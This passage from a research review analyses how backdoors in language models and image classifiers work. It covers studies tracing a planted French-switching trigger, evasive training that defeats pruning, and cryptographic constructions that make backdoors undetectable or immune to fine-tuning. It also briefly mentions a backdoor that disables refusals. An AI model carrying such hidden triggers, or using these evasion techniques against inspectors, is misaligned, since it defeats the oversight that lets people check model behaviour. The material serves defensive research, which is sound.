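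No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that many heads share the work. The low scores would also fit a mechanism that needs several heads to work at once.

In the second phase, the signal stays at the last position while the middle layers add little to it. No MLP from layer 5 to layer 30 had a positive effect when the researchers restored its output alone. The probes that classified triggered text as English were also in this phase, at layers 17 to 26.

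The attention output of layer 17 doesn't fit this quiet middle phase. Restoring it recovered 22% of the effect on average, but the figure varied widely between prompts, and turning it off didn't reliably stop the switch. Kulumba and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. The layer probably has some role, because the February study also found a head there that responded to both the French and the German trigger.

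The last MLP, in layer 31, carries out the third phase by converting the signal into higher logits for French words. Restoring this MLP's output alone recovered about 63% of the effect, roughly three times as much as restoring any other component.

### A single position that carries the signal

Kulumba and colleagues also tried the reverse intervention. In an intact run, they replaced the last position's vector at a single layer with the vector from a corrupt run. This stopped the switch whichever layer they chose. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions, even all at once, had almost no effect. They describe the last position as a serial bottleneck, meaning that the signal has no parallel route around it.

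Part of this result follows from how the model and the prompts work. A model of this kind always predicts the next word from the last position, so any behaviour, planted or not, has to pass through that position by the final layer. The trigger also ends the prompt, so overwriting the last position in an early layer destroys one of the nine trigger tokens. The result in the middle layers is more informative, because the earlier trigger tokens were still intact there and later heads could in principle have read them again, but the switch still did not happen.

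The bottleneck is a poor place to repair the model, because corrupting it also harms the model's general abilities. Kulumba and colleagues did not measure this damage systematically.

### Rearranging the trigger

The detector turns out to be less strict than the training data. The poisoned samples always contained the three words in the same order, but Kulumba and colleagues found that almost any order works:

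| Order of the three words | Switch to French |
|---|---|
| Original order (1, 2, 3) | 98.9% |
| Four other orders | 96.2–96.6% |
| Complete reversal (3, 2, 1) | 69.8% |

Scrambling the nine tokens across the words had a much larger effect. The model preferred French after 98% of intact triggers but only 12% of scrambled ones. The median logit difference between French and English words was +5.5 with the trigger, −0.5 with scrambled tokens and −0.7 with no trigger.

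Kulumba and colleagues infer that some heads first combine the tokens within each word, which requires those tokens to be in the right order, and that the contributions of the three words then add up at the last position. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why word order hardly matters. They suggest, however, that a complete reversal puts the words in positions that later heads aren't tuned to. The explanation fits the behaviour, but they did not identify separate heads for the three words.

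The scrambled prompts also served as a control for the circuit. They contain the same tokens as the real trigger, so an effect of the tokens alone should appear in both. With scrambled tokens, all 128 heads tested in layers 3 to 6 had effects near zero.

### Does the noise distort the measurements?

Using random noise to remove a trigger can make the model malfunction. In six of ten test cases, the model produced repeated characters, bits of code or other broken text instead of English. A patch might then appear to restore French when it mainly repairs the malfunction.

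Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts, replacing the trigger tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of" instead of adding noise. The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points for restoring the last position at layers 7, 15 and 31, and the last MLP. Overwriting the last position removed about 95% of the effect with ordinary words. With noise it removed more than 100%, because the damaged vector pushed the output further from French than the fully corrupted run did.

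In the early layers, the two sets of runs differed. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect in the noise runs and 47% in the runs with ordinary words. Noise at the other trigger positions apparently prevented the next few layers from using the restored vector. The repeated measurements still support the overall route, but its beginning is less certain. They did not include the scores of single heads, which noise could also have lowered, so the 3% maximum may be an underestimate.

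### Breaking the signal into features

Overwriting the last position replaces a vector of 4,096 numbers, most of them unrelated to the trigger. In September 2026, Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for something smaller to remove.

A single number in an activation vector rarely corresponds to a single property, because a network can store many properties as overlapping patterns across the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them:

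x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + h₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, and each d is a direction the autoencoder learned. Each h is the amount of that direction in x, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero. A feature is one direction together with its amount. To remove a feature, the researchers set its h to zero and run the rest of the model from the rebuilt activation. To induce the behaviour, they add a multiple of the feature's d to the activation on a prompt without a trigger.

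They looked for features that were active on the last trigger token but inactive on two controls, ordinary training text and ordinary requests to translate into the target language. The translation requests help exclude features that respond to any request for French. They then removed up to ten of the best candidates together, or added one at a time, and used a classifier to identify the language of the model's output.

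### Detectors and causal handles

At layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, but only those in the residual stream substantially affected the output language. Removing the attention or MLP features reduced how often the model responded in French or German by at most 4 percentage points, and adding one produced the target language on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

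The comparison puts attention and MLP features at a slight disadvantage, though. Layer 15's attention output contains only what that layer adds, whereas the residual stream contains the sum of what earlier layers have added. If attention heads assemble the trigger in layers 3 to 7, removing a later layer's contribution should leave most of the signal intact. In the 8-billion-weight model, Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features only at layers 15 and 26, so their results don't rule out early-layer attention features that causally affect the backdoor.

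The residual-stream result also depends on the autoencoder. Antoun and colleagues trained four at this site with the same method, varying the size of the dictionary and the number of features active at once:

| Features in the dictionary | Target number active per token | French rate with autoencoder inserted | French rate after removal | Best French rate from adding a feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
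| 32,768 | 1 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0% | not tested | 1% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% | 28% | 4% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0% | not tested | 1% |

Two of the four autoencoders rebuilt the activation so imperfectly that this alone stopped the switch. Antoun and colleagues rightly excluded them from the removal test because there was no switch left to remove. Only one of the four could reliably induce French. One success is enough to show that the activations contain something that can cause French output, but the method doesn't find it dependably. About 1% of the autoencoders' training text consisted of triggered examples, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't supply.

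Features in the last layer can also be misleading, because they seem to reflect the switch to French, which earlier layers have already determined. The best French feature there was active on 95% of the triggered prompts and promoted common French words. But removing the selected features did not stop the switch (the French rate was 77%, compared with 71% before), and adding one produced French in at most 3% of prompts.

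### German is easy to suppress and hard to induce

In the same successful autoencoder, removing the selected features also stopped the switch to German, but adding one never produced German. The separate series covering layers 1 to 31 had the same asymmetry. Adding a feature there hardly ever produced German, while it produced French at most 54% of the time, at layer 22.

Antoun and colleagues attribute the difference to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the feature from the autoencoder trained without triggers did make the model write German. One direction is therefore enough, even though the features selected for detecting the German trigger didn't have this effect.

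Some of those features may detect only that a trigger is present, while other components determine the language. In the successful autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector of both the French and the German trigger. Removing a shared detector could stop both language switches, but adding it would not necessarily produce German. A perfect detection score doesn't establish that a feature can tell the two triggers apart, because the control text contained neither.

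Sharing of this kind seems to increase with model size. In the 8-billion-weight model, the French and German triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible. In the smallest model, they shared none across ten layers. The overlap between the two triggers' head lists also rose with size, from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the next and 0.43 in the largest.

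### Shared heads and a hidden direction

The February and May studies appear at first to disagree. If the trigger uses the model's French machinery, its signal should look French inside the network, but the probes classify it as English through much of the later middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the natural French direction, so a measurement along that direction misses the signal.

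The two findings are compatible if they describe different stages of processing. The probes fail in layers 17 to 26, while the three heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30. The signal could pass through the middle layers in its own form, then use the ordinary French machinery near the output. However, Kulumba and colleagues found no comparable contribution from attention in layers 27 and 30. The studies used different baselines (fake triggers and noise) and different measures of French output, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

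The claim about a separate direction is also weaker than it sounds. To find the natural French direction, Kulumba and colleagues subtracted the activations for 30 English sentences from those for their French translations and averaged the differences. The 30 differences pointed roughly the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 the average was poorly defined, and they acknowledge that the French signal there has no stable axis to which another direction could be orthogonal. They base their argument on the interventions instead.

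The probes might have failed for the simpler reason that they had learned to recognize the language of the input, not the language of the next word. These were always the same in the sentences used to train the probes, but they differ on a triggered prompt, where the text so far is mostly English and the next word is French. A probe that recognized the input language would correctly classify such a prompt as English. The experiments therefore show that these probes miss the signal, which is a useful warning for defenders, but not that the signal avoids every representation of French.

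Adding one feature direction at layer 22 produced French in 54% of the untriggered prompts, even though the probes fail at that layer. So some direction at that depth controls the output language, whether or not it aligns with the direction for natural French.

Kulumba and colleagues also argue that the last MLP processes the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. But they used natural French prompts only for geometric comparisons, so their patching experiments don't measure how much this MLP contributes to ordinary French. The strongest evidence for borrowing is still the German result from February, where removing the shared heads harmed both the triggered behaviour and ordinary German.

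### Beyond Gaperon and language switching

The same five researchers wrote all three studies, and three of those researchers helped build Gaperon. Antoun and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on Apertus, another model family with a planted German trigger, but the trigger did not work reliably, perhaps because the training data included only 50 poisoned conversations, each repeated twice. Their autoencoders for the largest Gaperon model didn't train reliably either. The evidence for the three-phase circuit comes from one trigger in one model, since the patching results for German were too noisy to interpret.

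Language switching is also a favourable case for this account, because Gaperon could write French without the backdoor and so already had machinery the trigger could use. A backdoor that produces a secret string or a wholly new behaviour may have no such machinery. A harmful backdoor might reactivate something that safety training had suppressed, but none of the three studies tests this.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from other models and behaviours. It covers six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with up to eight backdoors in each, all triggered by three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the language, two made the text positive or negative in tone, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then removed one backdoor at a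 time by briefly training the model on examples in which ordinary text followed that backdoor's trigger.

Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German switch or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French switch. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors stayed almost fully intact when the other kinds were removed, although removing them weakened some of the others.

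These results suggest that backdoors share components in other model families too, but the shared part need not be a skill that the model already had. All eight triggers are odd groups of three words, so training a model to ignore one might teach it to ignore such groups in general. That would not fully explain the results, however, because the fixed sentences did not disappear. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours. Alternatively, a trigger may be able to switch on French and capital letters because they are general ways of writing, whereas the model has to learn "MY NAME IS BOB" as a specific response.

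## The view that localization comes from how attacks and measurements are designed

Most of the evidence for the previous two accounts comes from similar experiments. A researcher picks one fixed trigger and one target output, mixes poisoned examples into the training data and trains the network in the usual way. Even if every result from these experiments is correct, backdoors in general may not be localized. Perhaps a few units carry the backdoor because the researchers set an easy task, or only seem to carry it because the researchers' tools find some kinds of unit more readily than others.

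### What ordinary poisoning rewards

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over clean and poisoned examples, and that loss depends only on the network's outputs. If one network detects the trigger with three channels and another with three hundred, but both give the same outputs, their losses are equal. So the loss does not directly favor either spreading a backdoor across many channels or concentrating it in a few. The concentration in many image classifiers must come from something else, perhaps the simplicity of the trigger. A fixed patch looks the same in every poisoned image, so one strong detector is enough to recognize it.

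*MetaBackdoor* (2026) gives a small example of how the trigger can matter. It estimated how much each input token contributed to a language model's answer. Most of the contribution came from "cf" when that string was the trigger, but from a wider region around and after the length limit when the trigger was the length of the input. These estimates are correlational and concern parts of the input, not units in the network. Still, a model can't recognize length by detecting one odd word, so the few-detector solution may not be available for such a trigger.

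### Backdoors built by hand

An attacker who sets the weights directly doesn't have to accept whatever training produces. Hong and colleagues' handmade backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most about 3 percentage points. The altered networks were hard to distinguish from normal ones using a statistical search for outlying weights.

Handmade backdoors survived fine-pruning better than poisoned ones on one dataset and worse on another. Hong and colleagues pruned and fine-tuned the networks until clean accuracy had dropped by 5%. On photographs of house numbers, the handmade backdoors still worked 89% to 96% of the time, compared with 69% to 80% for backdoors planted by poisoning. On CIFAR-10, the handmade backdoors worked 81% to 90% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% for the poisoned ones.

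The handmade backdoors still used only a small share of each network's units. Hong and colleagues typically replaced one to three filters in the first convolutional layer, and they used 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer. A backdoor can therefore be localized without leaving outlying weights. If a search for outliers finds nothing, the backdoor may be spread out or merely well hidden.

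### Backdoors trained to resemble clean networks

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition between attackers and detectors. In one part, entrants trained 200 backdoored digit classifiers to be hard for existing detectors to distinguish from clean ones. The organizers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

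The best existing detector scored 94.1% on ordinary backdoors. It scored 73.9% on backdoored networks that the organizers had trained to stay similar to clean ones, and between 49% and 54% on the three leading entries. The scoring rule somewhat overstates how well these entries evade detection, because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 50%, where a defender could reverse the detectors' outputs. But a third detector, which learns from the submitted networks, also fell to chance.

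*ABS*, the scanner that stimulates one neuron at a time, scored only 62.9% on a larger set of evasive networks that the organizers trained. Few of those networks may have had a single neuron that could raise the target class's score. The low result could also reflect difficulty in reconstructing a working trigger, which the scanner also has to do, because the organizers had trained the networks to ignore patterns other than the exact trigger.

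New detectors then reversed the result. For the final round, the organizers built 1,000 digit classifiers and backdoored half of them with a leading entry's method. The existing detectors scored at most 60.3%, while the two best new ones scored 100%, one of them by analyzing the weights directly. In an earlier round, another team had reached 99.98% with simple summary statistics of each layer's weights.

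The evasive training hid the traces that older detectors relied on but left others in the weights. Competitors could train their detectors on labelled examples, which a defender facing an unknown attack would not have. The scores are also weak evidence about localization, because a statistic computed over a whole layer can change both when the backdoor alters a few of the layer's channels and when it alters most of them.

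### Training against outlying channels

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They examined twelve attacks, many of which hide the trigger in the image or keep triggered and clean activations similar. Like Zheng and colleagues, they measured how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger to an image. For ten of the attacks, they then deleted the channels whose sensitivity exceeded a threshold. In every case, some threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. This is a good test of localization, although a defender couldn't run it because it requires the real trigger.

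A backdoor can be localized even when its trigger is well hidden. A backdoor triggered by a slight warp of the image was easier to prune than one triggered by a visible patch. Xu and colleagues suspect that a network needs unusually strong internal features to respond to such a small change in its input.

They then designed an attack, Grond, whose training discourages any channel from standing out. The table below gives attack success rates for Grond and four of the other attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

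| Attack | No defence | Average after four pruning methods | Lowest after any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible patch | 100% | 33.9% | 1.1% |
| Slight warp | 99.4% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Blended image, designed to keep activations mixed | 99.7% | 66.1% | 1.6% |
| Trigger resembling the target class (Narcissus) | 99.6% | 84.5% | 49.2% |
| Grond | 98.0% | 91.7% | 85.2% |

The averages combine effective and ineffective methods, so the last column is a better guide to localization. A single suitable method removed the patch backdoor, but none of the four had much effect on Grond. The 1.6% for the blended image is less impressive than it looks, because clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%.

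Grond's training finds outlying channels from the weights in almost the same way as Channel Lipschitz Pruning, one of the four methods, so it was bound to do well against that one. Its resistance to the other three is more informative. Xu and colleagues also deleted the channels most sensitive to Grond's trigger, which reduced clean accuracy. They conclude that the backdoor is spread over many neurons.

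A backdoor that resists pruning could instead share its channels with the clean task, like the shared-channel backdoors in *Fine-Pruning*. Grond's trigger contains features that the network already associates with the target class, and Narcissus's trigger does too. Narcissus only poisons data and leaves the labels correct, yet its backdoor still worked half the time after the most effective pruning method. Some of Grond's resistance may therefore come from borrowing existing features, as the previous account would suggest, and not from spreading.

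### When removing one unit changes nothing

Ablating one unit at a time can miss a backdoor when either of two units is enough to trigger it, an arrangement Heimersheim and Nanda call OR. Suppose attention heads A and B each add 6 to the target output's logit when the trigger is present, and the correct answer would lead by 4 without their contributions. Removing either head alone still leaves the target ahead by 2, so neither head appears necessary.

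| Heads removed | Target's lead over the correct answer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 | Target |
| A only | 6 − 4 = 2 | Target |
| B only | 6 − 4 = 2 | Target |
| A and B | −4 | Correct answer |

Removing either head leaves the attack success rate at 100%, so a researcher who tests the heads one by one would conclude that neither matters. The logit difference falls from 8 to 2, which shows that each head has an effect. But this measure can also miss A's contribution if B is a backup head that adds its 6 only when A is missing, because the logit difference is then 2 both before and after A's removal.

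Redundant heads can make a localized backdoor look spread out, because removing any one of them has little effect. They can also make a backdoor look smaller than it is. Suppose heads A and B carry the same signal, and a third head, C, has to pass it on. Removing C stops the backdoor, but removing only A or only B does not, so ablating heads one at a time finds only C and makes a three-head pathway look like a single head.

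The remedy is to remove units together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than 700 trillion sets of ten. A common shortcut is to rank the heads by their individual effects and remove the top few together, but that ranking would put A and B near the bottom. The pruning experiments on image classifiers are less open to this criticism because they delete many channels at once and don't choose them by individual ablations.

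### A signal that is easy to read and hard to remove

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) studies backdoors in language models that reason without writing out their steps. Before it answers, such a model produces a vector, called a latent step, and feeds it back as its next input several times. The model in the main experiments had 124 million weights and took three latent steps to solve true-or-false logic puzzles. The string "cf" in the prompt made it give the wrong answer every time.

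Removing the most important attention head lowered the attack success rate by only 3 percentage points (an effect of 0.03). Parekh contrasts this with an effect of 0.90 for backdoors in ordinary language models and concludes that latent reasoning spreads the backdoor across the network.

The contrast is weak, though. Parekh cites the 0.90 from earlier work rather than measuring it. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), that work scored heads by their average causal effect on the backdoored output, which isn't the same as a drop in the success rate. Results for ordinary language models also vary widely. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), ablating single heads in the most important layers lowered the attack success rate by 38% to 60%. In the French circuit that Kulumba and colleagues traced, no single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, even though that trigger is an ordinary phrase.

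Parekh also removed the ten heads with the largest individual effects all at once. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 63%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 99% to 70%. Random guessing would score about 50% on both measures in a true-or-false task, so the removals seem to have damaged the whole model rather than the backdoor in particular. Because the heads were chosen by their individual effects, the test could also have missed redundant ones.

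Yet separate probes trained on the first, second and third latent steps all distinguished triggered from clean inputs perfectly. Deleting one direction from the latent vectors left the attack success rate at 100%, even when Parekh used the true labels to find the direction that best represented the trigger.

A signal can be readable everywhere and still be hard to remove if the network holds several copies of it. Suppose three numbers in a vector are each 5 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and later layers change the answer if the three add up to more than 4. A probe can detect the trigger from any one of the numbers. But deleting one leaves a sum of 10 and deleting two leaves 5, so the backdoor still works unless an ablation removes all three.

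Parekh gives a similar explanation, that the signal occupies many directions at once, but this can't be the whole explanation. In the example, the whole shift from (0, 0, 0) to (5, 5, 5) lies along one diagonal direction, so deleting that direction would erase the signal. In Parekh's model, then, either the shift must differ between inputs or the model must recover the signal from elsewhere. Both are plausible. The shift could differ because the backdoor swaps "true" and "false", so it has to push the answer in opposite directions on different puzzles. The model could recover the signal because "cf" is still in the prompt, where attention heads can read it again at each step.

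The second possibility might also explain a result from a multiple-choice task. When Parekh converted individual latent vectors into scores for the possible answers, the scores favoured the correct answer at every step, although the model's final answer was always wrong. Parekh infers that the wrong answer comes from the relationship between the vectors, but the trigger's effect may also partly bypass the vectors.

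A backdoor can be spread across the attention heads and still enter the model at a single place. A language model looks up the starting vector for each token in a table, and the attacker changes the row for "cf". Parekh found that the changed row differs measurably from the original and recommends checking the table as a simple defence.

### What attack success rates leave out

A lower attack success rate doesn't always mean the backdoor is gone. Suppose a trigger makes a language model refuse every request with the same sentence, and researchers count a success only if that exact sentence appears. They remove some attention heads and test 100 triggered prompts. The model gives the original refusal 60 times, refuses in different words 35 times and answers usefully 5 times. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 60%, but the trigger still prevents a useful answer 95% of the time.

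This kind of scoring can create false evidence of localization. The researchers might conclude that the heads they removed implemented much of the backdoor, when those heads mostly influenced the wording of the refusal. Similarly, if pruning makes an image classifier label a triggered stop sign "yield" instead of "speed limit", the attack success rate falls to zero, but the classifier still mislabels the sign. Measuring accuracy on triggered inputs would reveal the error.

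The success rate can also miss a trigger signal that hasn't changed the answer. In a weaker version of Parekh's backdoor, with a success rate of 63%, the trigger altered the latent steps on all 200 test prompts, though the model still answered 74 correctly.

### Which backdoors are realistic?

Defenders can reply that the unusual designs don't matter much in practice. Xu and colleagues found that most attacks that hide in the image or the activations still leave a few outlying channels. Ordinary poisoning also leaves traces elsewhere in the weights. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a test that looks for a single outlying class in a network's final layer. The test detected every backdoored network on datasets commonly used in this research. Defenders can also argue that poisoning is the most likely threat, because many attackers can slip examples into a training set but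 few control the training itself. An attacker who only supplies data can't add a penalty for outlying channels.

That is a good argument against treating Grond as typical. But an attacker who only supplies data can still choose the trigger, and Narcissus, which requires no control over training, resisted most of the pruning methods.

In a July 2026 post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues also question whether the usual experiments are realistic. They trained a few hundred backdoored language models and argue that cheap fine-tuning on one specific trigger often damages a model too much for it to be deployed. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, changed by between −7.5 and +10 points compared with models fine-tuned on clean data. In models with a backdoor that disables refusals, many tokens besides the planted trigger made the model comply with harmful requests.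 If the training changes behaviour this broadly, it may be hard to separate the units that implement the backdoor from units affected by the general damage.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could test the sceptical account by training the same model many times on one task, varying the type of trigger and whether training discourages outlying units. In each trained network, they would rank the units in several ways and remove growing sets of them together, with random sets of the same size as a control. They would look for the smallest set whose removal restores correct answers on triggered inputs without reducing accuracy on clean ones.

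If backdoors are inherently localized, this set should be small in every version. If localization depends on the design, the set should be small for a fixed patch with ordinary training and larger in other versions. If the backdoor relies on components that the model also needs for its normal task, there may be no such set.

Xu and colleagues have run part of this experiment. They trained InceptionNeXt, a newer image network, with Grond's trigger, with and without the pressure against outlying channels. They then fine-tuned both networks using a method that reduces unusually large weights. This cut the attack success rate from 96.8% to 2.4% in the network trained without the pressure, but only from 96.9% to 92.0% in the one trained with it. Both networks had the same trigger, so the difference came from the training objective.

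They also added the pressure to other attacks and applied Adversarial Neuron Pruning. With the pressure added, the patch backdoor succeeded far more often after pruning, but the slight warp gained little. Training can evidently make some backdoors much harder to remove, but a faint trigger may need a few strong detectors whatever the training objective. However, Xu and colleagues measured how well the backdoors survived these defences, not the smallest number of units each one needs.

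## The view that some backdoors cannot be found by inspection

The evasive networks in the Trojan Detection Challenge fooled the existing detectors, but new detectors caught the same kind of network in the same competition. An attacker who aims only to beat known detectors always risks being caught by a new one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues looked for backdoors with a mathematical guarantee that no efficient test can find them, including tests nobody has invented yet.

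Their attacker trains the network and doesn't have to rely on poisoned data. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. The trigger can therefore differ from one input to the next, unlike a sticker or a fixed phrase.

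### What "undetectable" means

Honest training and backdoored training both involve random choices, so each can produce many different networks. A test is a program that examines a network and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "honest". Its advantage is

advantage = | Pr[test outputs 1 on a backdoored network] − Pr[test outputs 1 on an honest network] |

A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a test that calls every network backdoored has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. Cryptographers then call the backdoored and clean networks computationally indistinguishable. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n, such as the length of the key. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n.

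This definition allows the two kinds of network to differ, so a test with unlimited time might still tell them apart. The definition also depends on which honest training procedure we compare with, which matters for several of the results below.

Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish two levels of access. A black-box test can only choose inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box test also receives all the weights. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes, a white-box test can check everything a black-box test can. Ablation, probes and activation patching all require white-box access.

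### A backdoor that checks a signature

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The owner of the signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient program can forge a valid signature, even when given many valid ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat part of the network's input as a possible signature. They split the input into a message w, one bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a string s. If h is the original network, the backdoored network computes

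output = the answer given by y, if s is a valid signature of (w, y)

output = h(w, y, s), otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) and writes the signature into s. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a 512-bit signature would fit into the lowest bits of 512 of them, where nobody would notice it.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable because the clean and backdoored networks differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging a signature. The result holds for any model. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

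A simpler version of the backdoor uses a secret pattern instead of a signature. The network divides the values in its input into n groups, and the pattern specifies whether each group must have an odd or even number of non-negative values. An ordinary input matches the pattern with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the attacker can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. But anyone who reads the pattern in the weights can do the same. A signature prevents this because the weights then contain only the verification key, which can't be used to produce a trigger.

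### Visible, but impossible to set off

The signature backdoor has a clear pathway, essentially the two-network design that Gu and colleagues called the simplest. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the checking circuit from someone who reads the weights. They show that a four-layer network can check one type of signature, so the circuit needn't make a deep network any deeper, but they do not prove that the circuit would look natural.

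A defender who found the circuit would still not have a trigger. Even with all the weights, finding a single input on which the two networks differ is as hard as forging a digital signature. The defender could therefore identify the detector but never see it fire, and would have no triggered run to compare with a clean one or to use for patching.

The proof does not rule out that the defender could still delete the circuit. The unit that activates on a valid signature would be inactive on every input the defender can produce, much like the idle channels that *Fine-Pruning* removes.

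Fine-tuning is less promising, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it. The rebuilt network runs three copies of the original and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero for every weight.

This design also defeats ablation of single units inside the copies, because the other two copies would outvote the damaged one. The same kind of redundancy can make ordinary ablation results misleading, but here it is deliberate.

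*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version, built in parallel with an image classifier. Checking the signature took considerable extra computation, and the scheme works only if users can't inspect the weights.

### A backdoor hidden in random weights

White-box undetectability requires a backdoored network's weights to look like those of a normally trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for two simple kinds of network whose hidden-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training.

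One is a random Fourier feature network. Each hidden unit computes

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, gᵢ is a list of random weights drawn from a normal distribution, bᵢ is a random constant, and gᵢ·x is the sum of the inputs weighted by gᵢ. Training sets only the output weights, which multiply the φᵢ. The sign of the sum of these products determines which of two classes the network outputs.

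The attacker runs the same training algorithm on the same data but tampers with the random numbers. They pick a secret key k, a list of numbers as long as the input, then draw weights gᵢ so that every gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. To trigger the backdoor, they add k to the input.

For example, suppose a unit has gᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0.1, so its output is cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If gᵢ·k = 3.5, adding the key changes the output to cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. Adding a whole number to the sum leaves the cosine unchanged, so the 3 has no effect, but the remaining 0.5 reverses the sign. The key reverses the sign of every hidden unit's output in this way, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the network chooses the other class.

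Someone who knew the key k could easily detect the tampering by computing gᵢ·k for each unit. The results would cluster tightly around 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, while untampered weights would give a smooth spread. In directions unrelated to the key, the tampered weights look normal.

Finding the layers without the key means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on such problems being hard. The undetectability proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems is too hard for any efficient quantum algorithm.

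Detectors that search for directions in which the data vary unusually fail here because the layers are so close together. If the key changes 100 inputs, the values of gᵢ·k have a standard deviation of about 20, but the layers are only 1 apart, so grouping the values into layers hardly changes their overall spread.

The other construction uses a layer of random ReLU units and compares their average activation with a threshold. The attacker draws weights that vary slightly more than usual along a secret direction that involves only a few input features. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input spreads out the units' weighted sums. ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so a wider spread raises the average. For example, sums of −1 and 1 give an average activation of 0.5, while sums of −3 and 3 give 1.5. The backdoor can therefore push the average above the threshold but not below it.

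Finding the secret direction is an instance of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting extra variance along a direction with few non-zero entries. The proof assumes that the planted clique problem is hard. That problem is to tell an ordinary random network of points from one with an added group of points that are all connected to each other.

### What is left for an inspector to find

The Fourier backdoor uses every hidden unit rather than a few dedicated ones, and those same units carry out the ordinary classification. It also has no separate detector, since adding the key reverses all the units in a single step.

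The weights still contain a mechanism, which the attacker can describe in one sentence. But an efficient method that reliably found this mechanism in backdoored networks and found nothing in honestly trained ones would be a successful white-box test, which the theorem rules out if the lattice assumption holds. This applies to any method that uses only the weights, the training data and inputs the defender can generate.

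The guarantee ends once the defender catches the attacker using the backdoor. The trigger is the same for every input, so subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the key, k. The defender can then see the layers in the weights and watch every unit change sign. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor replicable because anyone who has seen one use can repeat it, a weakness the signature backdoor doesn't have.

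The Fourier and ReLU results are also far from modern practice. Ordinary training changes every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can be made to survive further gradient descent. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proofs depend on a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives a precise standard for how weights without a backdoor should look. In a deep network, the trigger's signal would also have to pass through later layers.

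### Hiding the backdoor by obfuscating the whole network

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) extend white-box undetectability to deep networks, but they change the standard of comparison by assuming that even an honest developer scrambles the network before releasing it, for example to protect trade secrets. The developer converts the trained network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network.

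The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a procedure that rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish their obfuscated versions.

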